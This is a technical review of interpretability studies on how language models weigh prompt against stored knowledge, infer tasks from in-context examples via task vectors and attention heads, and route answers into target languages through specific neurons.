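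### Competition without an instruction

Ordinary prompts rarely specify whether a model should trust the prompt or its stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on prompts that didn't specify this and that put a false claim about a capital city just before the question. The models ranged from early GPT-2 and Pythia models with just over 100 million parameters to Qwen3-32B.

In 17 of the models, stored answers were clearly more common for countries that people often write about, as Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had found in older models. There was no such relationship in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. A simple two-way switch would produce the pattern seen in the 17 models only if the country itself affected the switch's setting. The pattern fits more naturally with a competition in which well-learned facts have stronger support.

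The two accounts are compatible if the direction shifts the balance between competing answers. For illustration, suppose the lead of the answer in the prompt is

$$D = (s_{\text{prompt}} - s_{\text{stored}}) + kx$$

where each *s* is the support for an answer, *x* is the coordinate along the direction and *k* measures how strongly later layers respond to it. If *D* is positive, the model follows the prompt.

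Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and that the stored answer has 2 points more support than the prompt's answer when the question is about France, but only 0.5 more when it is about a less familiar country. If *x* is 0, the model gives the stored answer for both. If *x* is 2, the direction adds 1 point in favour of the prompt's answer, which is enough to change the model's answer for the less familiar country but not for France. If *x* is 6, it adds 3 points, and the model follows the prompt for both. Explicit instructions and steering may also work by pushing *x* far enough to outweigh differences in support.

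Wording alone can also reverse the result. Some of the prompts in Fouilhé and colleagues ended in a question, while others ended in a sentence to complete, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, switching between these two forms changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest change.)

Irrelevant text had large effects too. In Pythia-2.8B, placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29% to 93%. In newer models, similar text often lowered this share, by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 in Mistral's Ministral-3 family. Every model was more likely to follow the false claim when a coherent passage supported the claim.

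These results show that a model doesn't always rely on the same source, and that a component found with one kind of prompt may behave differently with another. They are still consistent with a single direction, because the wording could affect the answer by changing the coordinate along it. Measuring that coordinate under each wording would show whether these effects pass through the same direction.

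A model may also follow the prompt because it has no stored answer that conflicts with it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors tested, even without a false claim in the prompt. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by training their direction only on questions that the model answered correctly under both instructions.

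Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the output stage of each model to its intermediate vectors. In every family, the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with the late appearance of "London" in Llama, although a model may select its source before the answer forms.

### What the direction may summarise

The coordinate after layer 16 could combine small contributions from many heads in layers 12 to 16, so a single direction does not imply a single component. Steering shows that later layers respond to the total, but it does not show how the model produced it.

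The boundaries of the range also depend partly on the search, which stops adding layers once the new answer reaches 88%. It could therefore find a sharp upper limit at layer 16 even if each layer added a similar amount, as in the invented example of a gradual switch. Minder and colleagues report that other sets of layers can also transfer the answers. Removing the contributions of layers 12 to 16 along the direction, one layer at a time, would show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect.

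It is also unclear whether the direction represents trust in a source or something narrower, such as a tendency to copy from the prompt. Both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the prompt contained the answer. In the arithmetic tests, the model had to evaluate expressions such as (5 + 1)/2 after the prompt changed one of the values. If the prompt redefines 5 as 9, the model has to calculate the correct answer under the "follow" instruction, which is 5. The models did better when the prompt gave a false result for the whole expression.

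Steering also worked on the arithmetic questions and on questions that required an extra step of reasoning, where it matched or outperformed written instructions. This is some evidence against pure copying. However, even the fine-tuned model did much worse on arithmetic, so matching it there is less demanding. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which examines knowledge conflicts in code generation, notes that most research on these conflicts has used question answering.

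### Conflicts between an image and stored knowledge

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, applied the same method to six models that take both images and text, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Their benchmark pairs an image that contradicts common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it.

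The models often failed to follow these instructions, although the relevant information was present. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the final-layer vectors of three models. When the original showed an animal with the wrong number of legs, people viewing the reconstruction counted the same wrong number in 93% to 98% of cases. The same models almost always failed on these images. The decoder had seen only ordinary photographs in training, so the unusual number must have come from the models' vectors.

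The researchers fine-tuned the models on one type of conflict, over settings such as the desert around the Eiffel Tower. They used the fine-tuned versions to find the relevant layers and learn a direction in each. Using patching, they located the choice in the middle to upper layers of all six models, at depths that varied with the architecture. The widest band covered 12 layers, from 10 to 21 in Qwen3.5-4B, which is weaker localisation than the five layers in Llama, although Li and colleagues describe the bands as narrow.

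They then applied each direction to the original model without an instruction. The table gives the average pair accuracy for images. An answer counted as correct here if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternative.

| Condition | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model with written instructions | 14.7% |
| Original model steered along a random direction | 5.9% |
| Original model steered along the learned direction | 37.7% |
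| Fine-tuned model with written instructions | 52.7% |

The drop with a random direction shows that the improvement does not come from just any intervention at those layers. Steering also helped on types of conflict that Li and colleagues had not used to learn the direction. But it left most pairs wrong, and it reached only 17.9% under a stricter test that required the model to write the exact answer.

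Li and colleagues learned their direction by optimisation, so they claim only that it can control the choice in the original model, not that the model was already using it. Minder and colleagues go further and suggest that their direction is fundamental to the model. The link between the coordinate and performance in Llama supports this better than successful steering alone would, but the suggestion is still stronger than the evidence.

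*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a head-level study of conflicts between images and stored knowledge, reaches a partly different conclusion. It attributes the resolution of these conflicts to a small set of heads in the upper layers, which respond specifically to conflict rather than to images in general. It also finds that attention favours the image while MLPs reinforce stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues found that patching MLPs had little direct effect, but they tested only the last token and only text.

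### When the sources agree or complement each other

Real questions often require information from both the prompt and memory. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) tested whether one direction is enough for such questions, using the same three model families as Minder and colleagues. Their tests included questions where the two sources agree, where each supplies part of the answer, and where the prompt is irrelevant.

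On the single direction, the coordinates for these cases overlapped and averaged close to zero. This is expected if the direction represents the balance between the prompt and memory. The difference is 2 if the prompt contributes 5 units and memory 3, but also if the prompt contributes 2 and memory nothing, so a single number cannot distinguish the two combinations.

Islam and colleagues therefore learned two perpendicular directions, one for each source. When they removed the instruction and set both coordinates by hand, the models gave the same answer as with a written instruction in 83% to 96% of cases. These cases included an instruction to use both sources, which the original task did not have.

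Their criticism shows a limit on what the single direction can describe, but it does not refute the earlier result. When the prompt and stored knowledge directly conflict, the model has to settle on one answer, and the balance between them may be all that matters. A second coordinate becomes useful when both sources can be strong or both can be weak.

The balance can also change while a model writes. Islam and colleagues tracked the two coordinates as models generated explanations token by token. The prompt usually dominated at first. Both sources then contributed, with memory contributing slightly more. The balance fluctuated more in longer explanations. A single setting that works for a one-word answer may therefore not suit a whole paragraph.

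In Llama-3.1-8B, passages with unsupported claims leaned more towards memory. To test whether this contributed to the errors, Islam and colleagues steered 450 responses towards the average coordinates of accurate ones. A larger Llama model judged that 243 responses contained unsupported claims before steering and 193 after. The two directions evidently affect how a model uses its sources in longer text. Most of the errors remained, however, and Islam and colleagues accept that other mechanisms must contribute to them.

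## Inferring the task from examples in the prompt

A language model given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" will usually continue with "small". The prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to infer from two examples that the task is to give opposites. It learned many tasks in training and could also translate "big" into French, write it in capitals or turn it into "bigger", but the examples determine which task it performs.

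Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt with examples is a few-shot prompt, and one without them is a zero-shot prompt. The word that still needs an answer, here "big", is the query. If a few components determine that the task is to give antonyms, copying their signal into a prompt that contains only "big:" should still produce "small".

### Moving a task to another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran this test on 18 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and naming capital cities. They wanted to know whether in-context learning can be split into two steps:

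$$\theta = \mathcal{A}(S), \qquad y = f(x; \theta)$$

The first step compresses the examples *S* into a vector *θ*, the task vector. The second applies that vector to the query *x* without using the examples again.

An ordinary run mixes inferring the task with applying it to the query, because attention at the last token can read both the examples and the query in every layer. To separate the two steps, Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query. For antonyms, they run the model on "hot: cold, tall: short, old:", where "old" is the dummy query, and store the residual stream at the final colon after some layer *L*. They then run the model on "big:" alone and replace the vector at the colon, after the same layer, with the stored one. The stored vector can't contain the answer "small", because "big" was not in the first prompt. The later layers can't read the examples either, because the second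 prompt has none.

In seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. The exchange worked best at a layer in the middle part of the network.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts with examples of a different task. When the examples showed the last item of a list as the answer, the model gave the last item 95% of the time. With the vector for "first item" inserted, it gave the first item 78% of the time. The examples were still in the prompt, so the later layers could have used them to restore the original task, but they mostly did not.

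These results locate the choice of task at one token and a rough depth. They do not identify any components, because the stored vector includes everything the earlier layers wrote at that token. The answers were only one token long, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

### The heads behind a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to individual attention heads. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) follows their procedure closely and describes it for Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta. The first step is to average each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts, each with ten examples of the task. The second uses 25 prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold", which no longer demonstrate the task.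 In these prompts, researchers replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The mean rise is the head's average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\left[P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a \leftarrow \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, *y* is the correct answer, *a* is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is its average. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream at the end of "good:" makes the model answer "bad".

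In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effects were mostly the same across tasks. In most of the models they tested, such heads were concentrated in the middle layers. But even the most influential heads each raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 5 percentage points in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, so no single head selects the task by itself.

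Researchers choose how many heads go into the vector. The steering comparison used 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B, while *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 in the same model. A claim that "the function-vector heads" carry a task can therefore refer to about 2% of a model's heads or about 10%.

Researchers usually add the vector about a third of the way through the network, at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, although many of the heads that produce it come later. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which extracts a vector from each prompt separately, reports that accuracy peaks when the vector is added at about this depth and drops sharply after it. Presumably the vector has to be added early enough for later layers to use it.

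Some of the candidate heads work against the task. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models and found "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. If the writers added 3 to the score of "small" and the cancellers subtracted 2.8, removing both groups would lower the score by only 0.2, and the heads would look unimportant. A canceller for one task can support the correct answer in another, much as context heads and memory heads can switch roles.

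### Knowing the options and picking one

The examples in a classification prompt teach two things that can be studied separately. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". The model has to learn that the answer is one of these two words, and which reviews get which word. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these task recognition and task learning, and looked for separate heads for each in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

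Their scores use the directions with which the output stage scores each word. The directions for all the labels in a task span a small subspace. If *P* is the projection onto that subspace, *a* is a head's output at the last token, $y^*$ is the correct label and *y'* is a wrong one, the scores are

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y'}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

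For example, suppose the directions for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the review is positive. A head whose output has coordinates 3 and 3 along them scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with coordinates 1 and −1 scores 1.4 for both.

Neither score is enough to show that a head matters. A head that suppressed both labels would get the same recognition score as one that promoted them, and a head with a tiny output can get a high learning score because the output's length cancels out. Like direct logit attribution, both scores can also miss a head that acts through later heads.

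Ablation provides better evidence. In Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues removed the 3% of heads that scored highest for each type and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the top recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, so accuracy also fell sharply. Without the top learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% and the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label, but more often the wrong one.

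Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend mainly to the text of the query. On film reviews, the recognition heads were in significantly deeper layers than the learning heads, which is surprising if a model has to recognise the options before choosing between them. However, heads with large outputs along the label directions get higher recognition scores, and such outputs may simply be more common near the end of the network.

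Yang and colleagues then disrupted one job at a time. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no sensible rule to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads was still very damaging. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, removing the recognition heads had little effect. They interpret these results as evidence that the two sets of heads are independent. The second result also suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular label words, since the model still has to recognise 0 and 1 as the options and presumably uses other heads to do so.

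Inserting the heads' summed outputs into zero-shot prompts tests whether those outputs are enough to perform the task without examples. On the classification tasks, the recognition heads restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, and the learning heads had a weaker effect. The learning heads worked better when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers. A vector that restores classification accuracy may therefore do so mainly by supplying the possible answers.

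An inserted vector can transfer the kind of answer without the rule for finding it. In an extreme case, reported in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) inserted a vector for country capitals into GPT-2 small. The model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. An antonym vector would be a similar partial success if it made the model answer "big:" with an adjective that doesn't mean the opposite.

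### Combining the examples

The heads that write a function vector need information from the examples. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that the task vector is a linear combination of the preceding examples. In the simplest arrangement, the model would process each example separately, and heads at the final token would add up the results.

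Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this arrangement in Google's Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including capitals and the past tense. They cut connections between chosen positions in the prompt by replacing the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer at once.

They started with a minimal set of connections. The answer in each example could read its own input, as "cold" would read "hot", and the final separator could read the example answers and the query. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on country capitals and capitalising words. When they also let the examples read earlier examples, all five tasks reached at least 90% of normal accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

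Information therefore passes between the examples before it reaches the final token. The connections between examples are in the lower half of the network, and most connections to the final token are in the middle and upper layers. Most function-vector heads are among those that connect to the final token. The Markov-chain networks had a simpler version of this structure, in which an MLP encoded each pair of states before attention averaged them.

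Bakalova and colleagues tested what the final token collects by replacing only what it reads from the example answers. The model stayed accurate when the replacements came from other correct pairs, so the signal does not depend on the particular words. When they came from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, which matches athletes to their sports, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy, apparently because the task only requires information that the inputs are people and the answers are sports.

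The connections between examples matter most when some examples are misleading. The past tense of "put" is "put", so an example with this verb fits both the past-tense task and the task of copying the word. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model still gave the right answer 95% of the time. The minimal circuit, which had scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, fell to 56%, and its errors were mostly copies of the word. Including a larger set of connections between the examples raised its accuracy to almost 90%.

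These connections could help in two ways. The ambiguous examples could take on the past-tense meaning from the clear ones, or the clear ones could change in a way that outweighs the ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing what the final token reads from each kind of example. Replacing what it reads from the ambiguous examples had little effect, but doing the same for the clear ones drastically reduced accuracy, even when the replacements came from prompts in which every example was clear. The presence of ambiguous examples evidently changes what the clear ones contribute, and the final answer depends on this change.

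This complicates the account in which a few heads at the final token select the task, because those heads pass on a selection that earlier layers helped to make at other positions. Bakalova and colleagues did not identify the heads and MLPs responsible for that earlier work, and they chose tasks that Gemma-2 2B already did well. However, their circuits also recovered at least 90% of normal accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions.

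### Tokens that contain the task but do not trigger it

If the examples gradually build up a representation of the task, many places in the prompt might yield a working task vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, 2025) looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They stored vectors at the colon before the final answer and at the other formatting tokens, then inserted each at the matching token of a zero-shot prompt.

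The vectors from the final colon restored most tasks, while those from the other tokens restored almost nothing, with a few exceptions. Yet a linear probe on any of these tokens could identify, almost without error, which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. The probe also did well on a smaller group of tasks that shared the same vocabulary, so it was not just detecting different words. Li and colleagues call the transferable representation "just-in-time" because it appears when the model is about to answer.

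The comparison between tokens is not quite equal, because a vector inserted at the final colon affects the answer directly, while one inserted at "Q" has an effect only if later tokens attend to it. When Li and colleagues moved vectors from other tokens to the final colon, some of them partly restored the task. The information at those tokens therefore has some effect, though much less than the information at the final colon.

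The vector at the final colon improved as the number of examples increased from 1 to 32, roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the full prompt. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three. The models became much better at these tasks with more examples, but a vector from a 32-example prompt recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Qwen3 models had difficulty with the same two tasks.

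The counting tasks are good evidence against a single vector as a general explanation, because the models had clearly inferred the task. They may keep the relevant information in several tokens or layers. Or the vector may contain the task, but overwriting the residual stream may destroy information needed for counting. Li and colleagues also tried adding function vectors, which overwrites nothing, and these tasks remained difficult. However, all their main tests changed one token in one layer, so they could not restore a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

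One vector may also not be enough for a longer answer. Li and colleagues made prompts in which the model had to apply different tasks to successive words, such as giving the antonym of the first word but not of the second. The vector from the final colon triggered only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before each answer, but inserting those alone did not fully restore the tasks either. When the same task applied to every word, one vector was sometimes enough for the whole answer. A model may therefore have to select a task again each time the task changes.

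### Heads that name the task

An instruction such as "The antonym of big is" can also specify the antonym task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether instructions and examples activate the same heads. It cites earlier work which found that function vectors taken from instructions depend on mostly different heads than function vectors taken from examples.

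Yang and colleagues applied the output stage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the outputs of single heads, to see which words each output most resembles. On antonym prompts, head 22 in layer 13 produced words such as "opposite" and "reverse". On prompts asking for plurals, the same head produced "multiple". They call such heads lexical task heads, because their outputs correspond to words for the task rather than its answer.

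On average across 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. These heads were largely different from the model's function-vector heads. Hendel and colleagues exchanged whole vectors, which would have transferred the signals from both kinds of head, and their task vector for translating French into English did partly decode to the word "English".

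Yang and colleagues tested whether the lexical task heads affect the answer by taking the heads' average outputs from prompts about capital cities, scaling them up and inserting them into prompts such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. The effect was similar whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not work, even though some of the same heads take part in both. The content of a head's output therefore selects the task, and knowing which heads are active is not enough to identify it.

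Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. Increasing these heads' outputs corrected some of the failures, and more of the later fact-retrieving heads then promoted the right answer.

Some failures seem to come from competition between tasks. In one prompt, the examples match Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, and the query is "Bluesmobile", a car from a film. The intended answer is the car's producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country of origin, so that example fits either task. Prompts that contained it activated the heads for countries more and the heads for producers less. Ambiguous verbs create a similar problem for Gemma-2 2B, but there the model usually follows the clear examples.

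The definition of a lexical task head is loose. A head qualifies if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of task descriptions in at least 10% of the prompts. The researchers chose the lists themselves, although lists written by several language models led to similar heads. Scaling up the heads' outputs may also make the model produce the word for the task instead of performing it. When Yang and colleagues moderately strengthened the heads for the programming language Python, the model switched from JavaScript to Python in 90% of cases, but when they strengthened them too much, it just repeated "Python". This is less of a problem for antonyms, because "opposite" is not the answer to "big:".

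Yang and colleagues accept that these heads are only part of how the model represents a task, because their effect varies so much. But finding a second set of heads that can trigger the same tasks still makes it harder to treat function vectors as the model's only task signal.

### Two methods, two sets of heads

Adler and colleagues provide the most direct test of how much the set of heads depends on the method. They compared selection by average indirect effect with a method that needs no shuffled prompts. It first estimates what each head would normally add at a colon, using the head's average attention to each type of token and the average content it reads from them in a large collection of text. They call this the mean field. The head's deviation for a task is the difference between its average output on the task's prompts and this estimate:

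$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task prompts}}[a] - \hat{a}$$

The method selects the heads with the longest deviation vectors. These are the heads that behave most unusually when the prompt contains examples of the task, whether or not this affects the answer.

For each of six tasks in Gemma-2 2B, Adler and colleagues chose ten heads with each method. They built one vector from the heads' average outputs and another from their deviations. The table gives the percentage of new zero-shot prompts that the model answered correctly after they inserted each vector.

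| Task | Heads chosen by both methods | Indirect-effect heads: average output | Indirect-effect heads: deviation | Mean-field heads: average output | Mean-field heads: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 of 10 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 2–3 of 10 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 3 of 10 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 2 of 10 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
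| Country to currency | 2–3 of 10 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 2 of 10 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two methods agreed on only two or three heads per task. This is better than chance, since two random sets of ten from the model's 208 heads would share about half a head on average. Noisy data does not seem to explain the low agreement, at least for the mean-field method, which chose seven to ten of the same heads when the researchers changed the prompts. The methods also chose heads in different layers, 12 to 15 for the indirect-effect method and 6 to 9 for the mean-field method.

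For antonyms, either set of heads can trigger the task in about 80% of cases with the better of its two vectors, and the difference between the sets is within the margin of error. A researcher who used only one method could reasonably conclude that the antonym task is localised in layers 12 to 15, or in layers 6 to 9, depending on the method. For capitals, only the indirect-effect heads worked, while for French translation the mean-field heads did much better.

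How the vector is built also affects accuracy. With the same ten indirect-effect heads, subtracting the expected output raised antonym accuracy from 57% to 82%. A weak function vector therefore doesn't prove that its heads were the wrong ones. In GPT-J, the two methods shared four to seven of their ten heads and performed equally well, so how much they differ also depends on the model.

A compact vector can thus be enough to trigger a task without being the only way the model normally represents it. Bakalova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which erasing the function-vector heads' outputs prevented in-context learning, so models do rely on these heads in normal use. But a model can also keep information about the task elsewhere, including in the contextualised examples, at other tokens and in the lexical task heads.

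The two sets of heads in Gemma-2 2B may be two parts of one path, like the MLP and attention head in the Othello model, rather than alternatives. The heads in layers 6 to 9 could write a signal that those in layers 12 to 15 pass on. Adler and colleagues compared the effects of inserting each set's vector, which cannot distinguish a path from redundancy. Removing the sets while the model runs on ordinary few-shot prompts, first separately and then together, would help to tell the two apart.

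## Choosing the language of the answer

To complete "The opposite of 'small' in French is", a model has to find the idea of bigness and express it in French. Many researchers think that the early layers of a multilingual model convert words from any language into a partly shared representation, the middle layers solve the task in that representation, and the last few layers convert the result into the language of the answer. If so, the computations that produce "big" and "grand" would be mostly the same and differ only near the end.

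Much of the evidence comes from reading out intermediate layers with the model's own output stage, a method called the logit lens:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector after layer $i$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that scores every token. If the lens gives "big" at layer 25 and the model then outputs "grand", the vector at layer 25 seems to represent the right concept, but in English instead of French.

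### Right answers in the wrong language

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to word translation in two models with 8 billion parameters. Aya-23 had instruction training in 23 languages and Llama-3.1 in eight. The models translated 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and the researchers read out the last ten layers.

In one case, the Spanish word "lento" should have been translated into Uzbek as "sekin", but the third-to-last layer gave the Vietnamese word for "slow". In another, the target was the Turkish word for "animal", but the fifth-to-last layer gave the Korean word with the Turkish plural ending "-lar" attached. Of the correct final answers, 92.6% in Aya-23 and 91.6% in Llama-3.1 had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target.

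Bafna and colleagues located the change by calculating, at each layer, what share of the outputs with the right meaning was in the target language. The layer of switch is the one where this share rises most. If the share were 10%, 15%, 60% and 90% after layers 28, 29, 30 and 31, the switch would be at layer 30. The layer of switch varied with the language pair, within the last four layers of Aya-23 and the last three of Llama-3.1.

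This definition always gives a layer, even when the change is gradual, and Bafna and colleagues describe the shift as fairly fluid. In their whole-sentence examples, different words change language at different depths. In a translation from French into Chinese, the readout at layer 25 was mostly English. By layer 29 only the word "minute" was still in English, and at layer 32 the whole sentence was in Chinese.

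English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate outputs in Llama-3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23, so the shared representation is not simply English. It also depends partly on the target language. Given Spanish words, Aya-23 reached the right meaning at some intermediate layer 32.9 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic.

The two stages can fail separately. In 91.1% of the cases where Llama-3.1 failed to translate a Spanish word into Marathi, an earlier layer had contained the right meaning. This measure is lenient, because it counts a word as solved if any intermediate layer gives a correct translation in any of the languages except the source. Words spelled the same in several languages, such as "animal", also make it hard to tell which language an output is in.

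A more basic limitation for studying routing is that the lens decodes middle layers with an output stage trained for the last one. A language-neutral idea might therefore come out as an English word because that word's direction is the closest. The lens can also miss a signal that means "answer in French" if the output stage doesn't convert it into words. The prompt names the target language, so a model could settle on French long before any French word appears. In Llama-3.1's knowledge conflicts, the choice of source likewise came several layers before the answer. The layer of switch is thus where the language becomes visible in the prediction, which may be well after the model has selected it. Bafna and colleagues did not intervene on the models to test this.

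### Neurons that move sentences between languages

Tezuka and Inoue (2025) ran interventions in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They compared English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which all have 32 layers. The vectors for whole sentences formed a separate cluster for each language in the early layers. These clusters moved together in the middle layers and separated again at the end, though Japanese and Korean stayed partly apart even in the middle.

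Tezuka and Inoue proposed that individual MLP neurons cause these movements. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, in which the neuron's activation $\alpha_i$ multiplies a fixed vector $v_i$. They scored each neuron by how much its term moves a sentence towards the centre *C* of a cluster:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{mean}\left[\cos(h + \alpha_i v_i,\, C) - \cos(h,\, C)\right]$$

Here *h* is the residual stream just before the MLP, and the mean is over sentences. Type-1 neurons move sentences towards the shared region, whose centre is the average of English sentences and their translations. Type-2 neurons move them towards the cluster of one language. The researchers searched for Type-1 neurons only in layers 1 to 20 and for Type-2 neurons only in layers 21 to 32, so the order of the two types is an assumption of the method. Within layers 21 to 32, they found most Type-2 neurons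 in the final layer.

They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of one type (about 0.2% of the model's neurons) to zero. Without the Type-1 neurons, the vector for a sentence was no longer much closer to the vector for its translation than to the vector for an unrelated sentence. Llama 3 also became worse at factual questions it had answered well. Its average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian but only from 0.64 to 0.58 in Korean. Deactivating random neurons from the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04.

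These neurons clearly matter, but the pattern across languages doesn't fit the hypothesis well. If the neurons move a language towards the shared region, Korean should depend on them more than Italian does, because it starts further away.

Without the Type-2 neurons, sentences moved less far towards their own language's cluster in the last layers. Different languages share some of these neurons. Dutch and Italian shared about 675 of their top 1,000 Type-2 neurons in Llama 3, and Japanese and Dutch shared about 375. Deactivating the Dutch neurons changed the vectors of Italian sentences almost as much as deactivating the Italian ones.

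### A change of language or general damage

If the Type-2 neurons only set the output language, a model without them should still give sensible answers, but in the wrong language. Tezuka and Inoue checked this by reading 50 open-ended responses per language. Llama 3 often produced gibberish but sometimes gave a coherent and relevant answer in another language. Mistral's answers became more repetitive or stopped too early, and a few switched from Italian to English. Aya Expanse repeated itself a lot, and some of its answers were in another language or a mixture of two. The new language tended to be one with a nearby cluster, such as Chinese for Japanese prompts.

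When the researchers deactivated the Type-1 neurons instead, Llama 3 produced only gibberish, and the other two models became less fluent without any reported change of language.

The coherent answers in another language are the most useful evidence, since removing almost any important part of a network can cause gibberish. They suggest that Type-2 neurons have some specific influence on the language. But Tezuka and Inoue do not report how often such answers occurred, and they judged the texts themselves, relying on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. The gibberish could mean that the neurons also have other functions, or that setting them to zero gave later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

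### Finding language-specific neurons

Most searches for language neurons ignore where a neuron pushes the residual stream and look at when it is active. The usual method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), records how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language, converts these rates into shares $q_k$ that add up to one, and computes their entropy:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

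Suppose a neuron is positive on 60% of Japanese tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of six other languages. Japanese then accounts for 83% of the sum of the seven rates, and the entropy of the seven shares is 0.75. A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, 1.95. LAPE selects the neurons with the lowest entropy.

A neuron can also distinguish languages without ever being positive. If its activation is usually around −0.05 in English and −0.25 in every other language, it carries information about English, but LAPE treats it as inactive in all of them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full distributions of activations. For each pair of languages, it calculates how much the two distributions overlap:

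$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right) dv$$

The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. The method selects a neuron if its distribution for one language, or for a small group of languages, overlaps little with its distributions for all the others.

For seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons, with only 989 in both sets. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Per neuron, this harmed prediction in the target language 4.9 times as much for the new set as for LAPE's, with little effect on the other languages. Shifting randomly chosen neurons by a matching amount had about 1% of the effect.

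For English, the measured effect depends heavily on the choice of intervention. Replacing the activations of the 188 English neurons with their average in other languages raised the model's prediction error on English text by 1.466, but setting them to zero raised it by only 0.011. Most of these neurons have a slightly negative average activation in English, so setting them to zero changes them little. Zero ablation alone would therefore make them seem unimportant.

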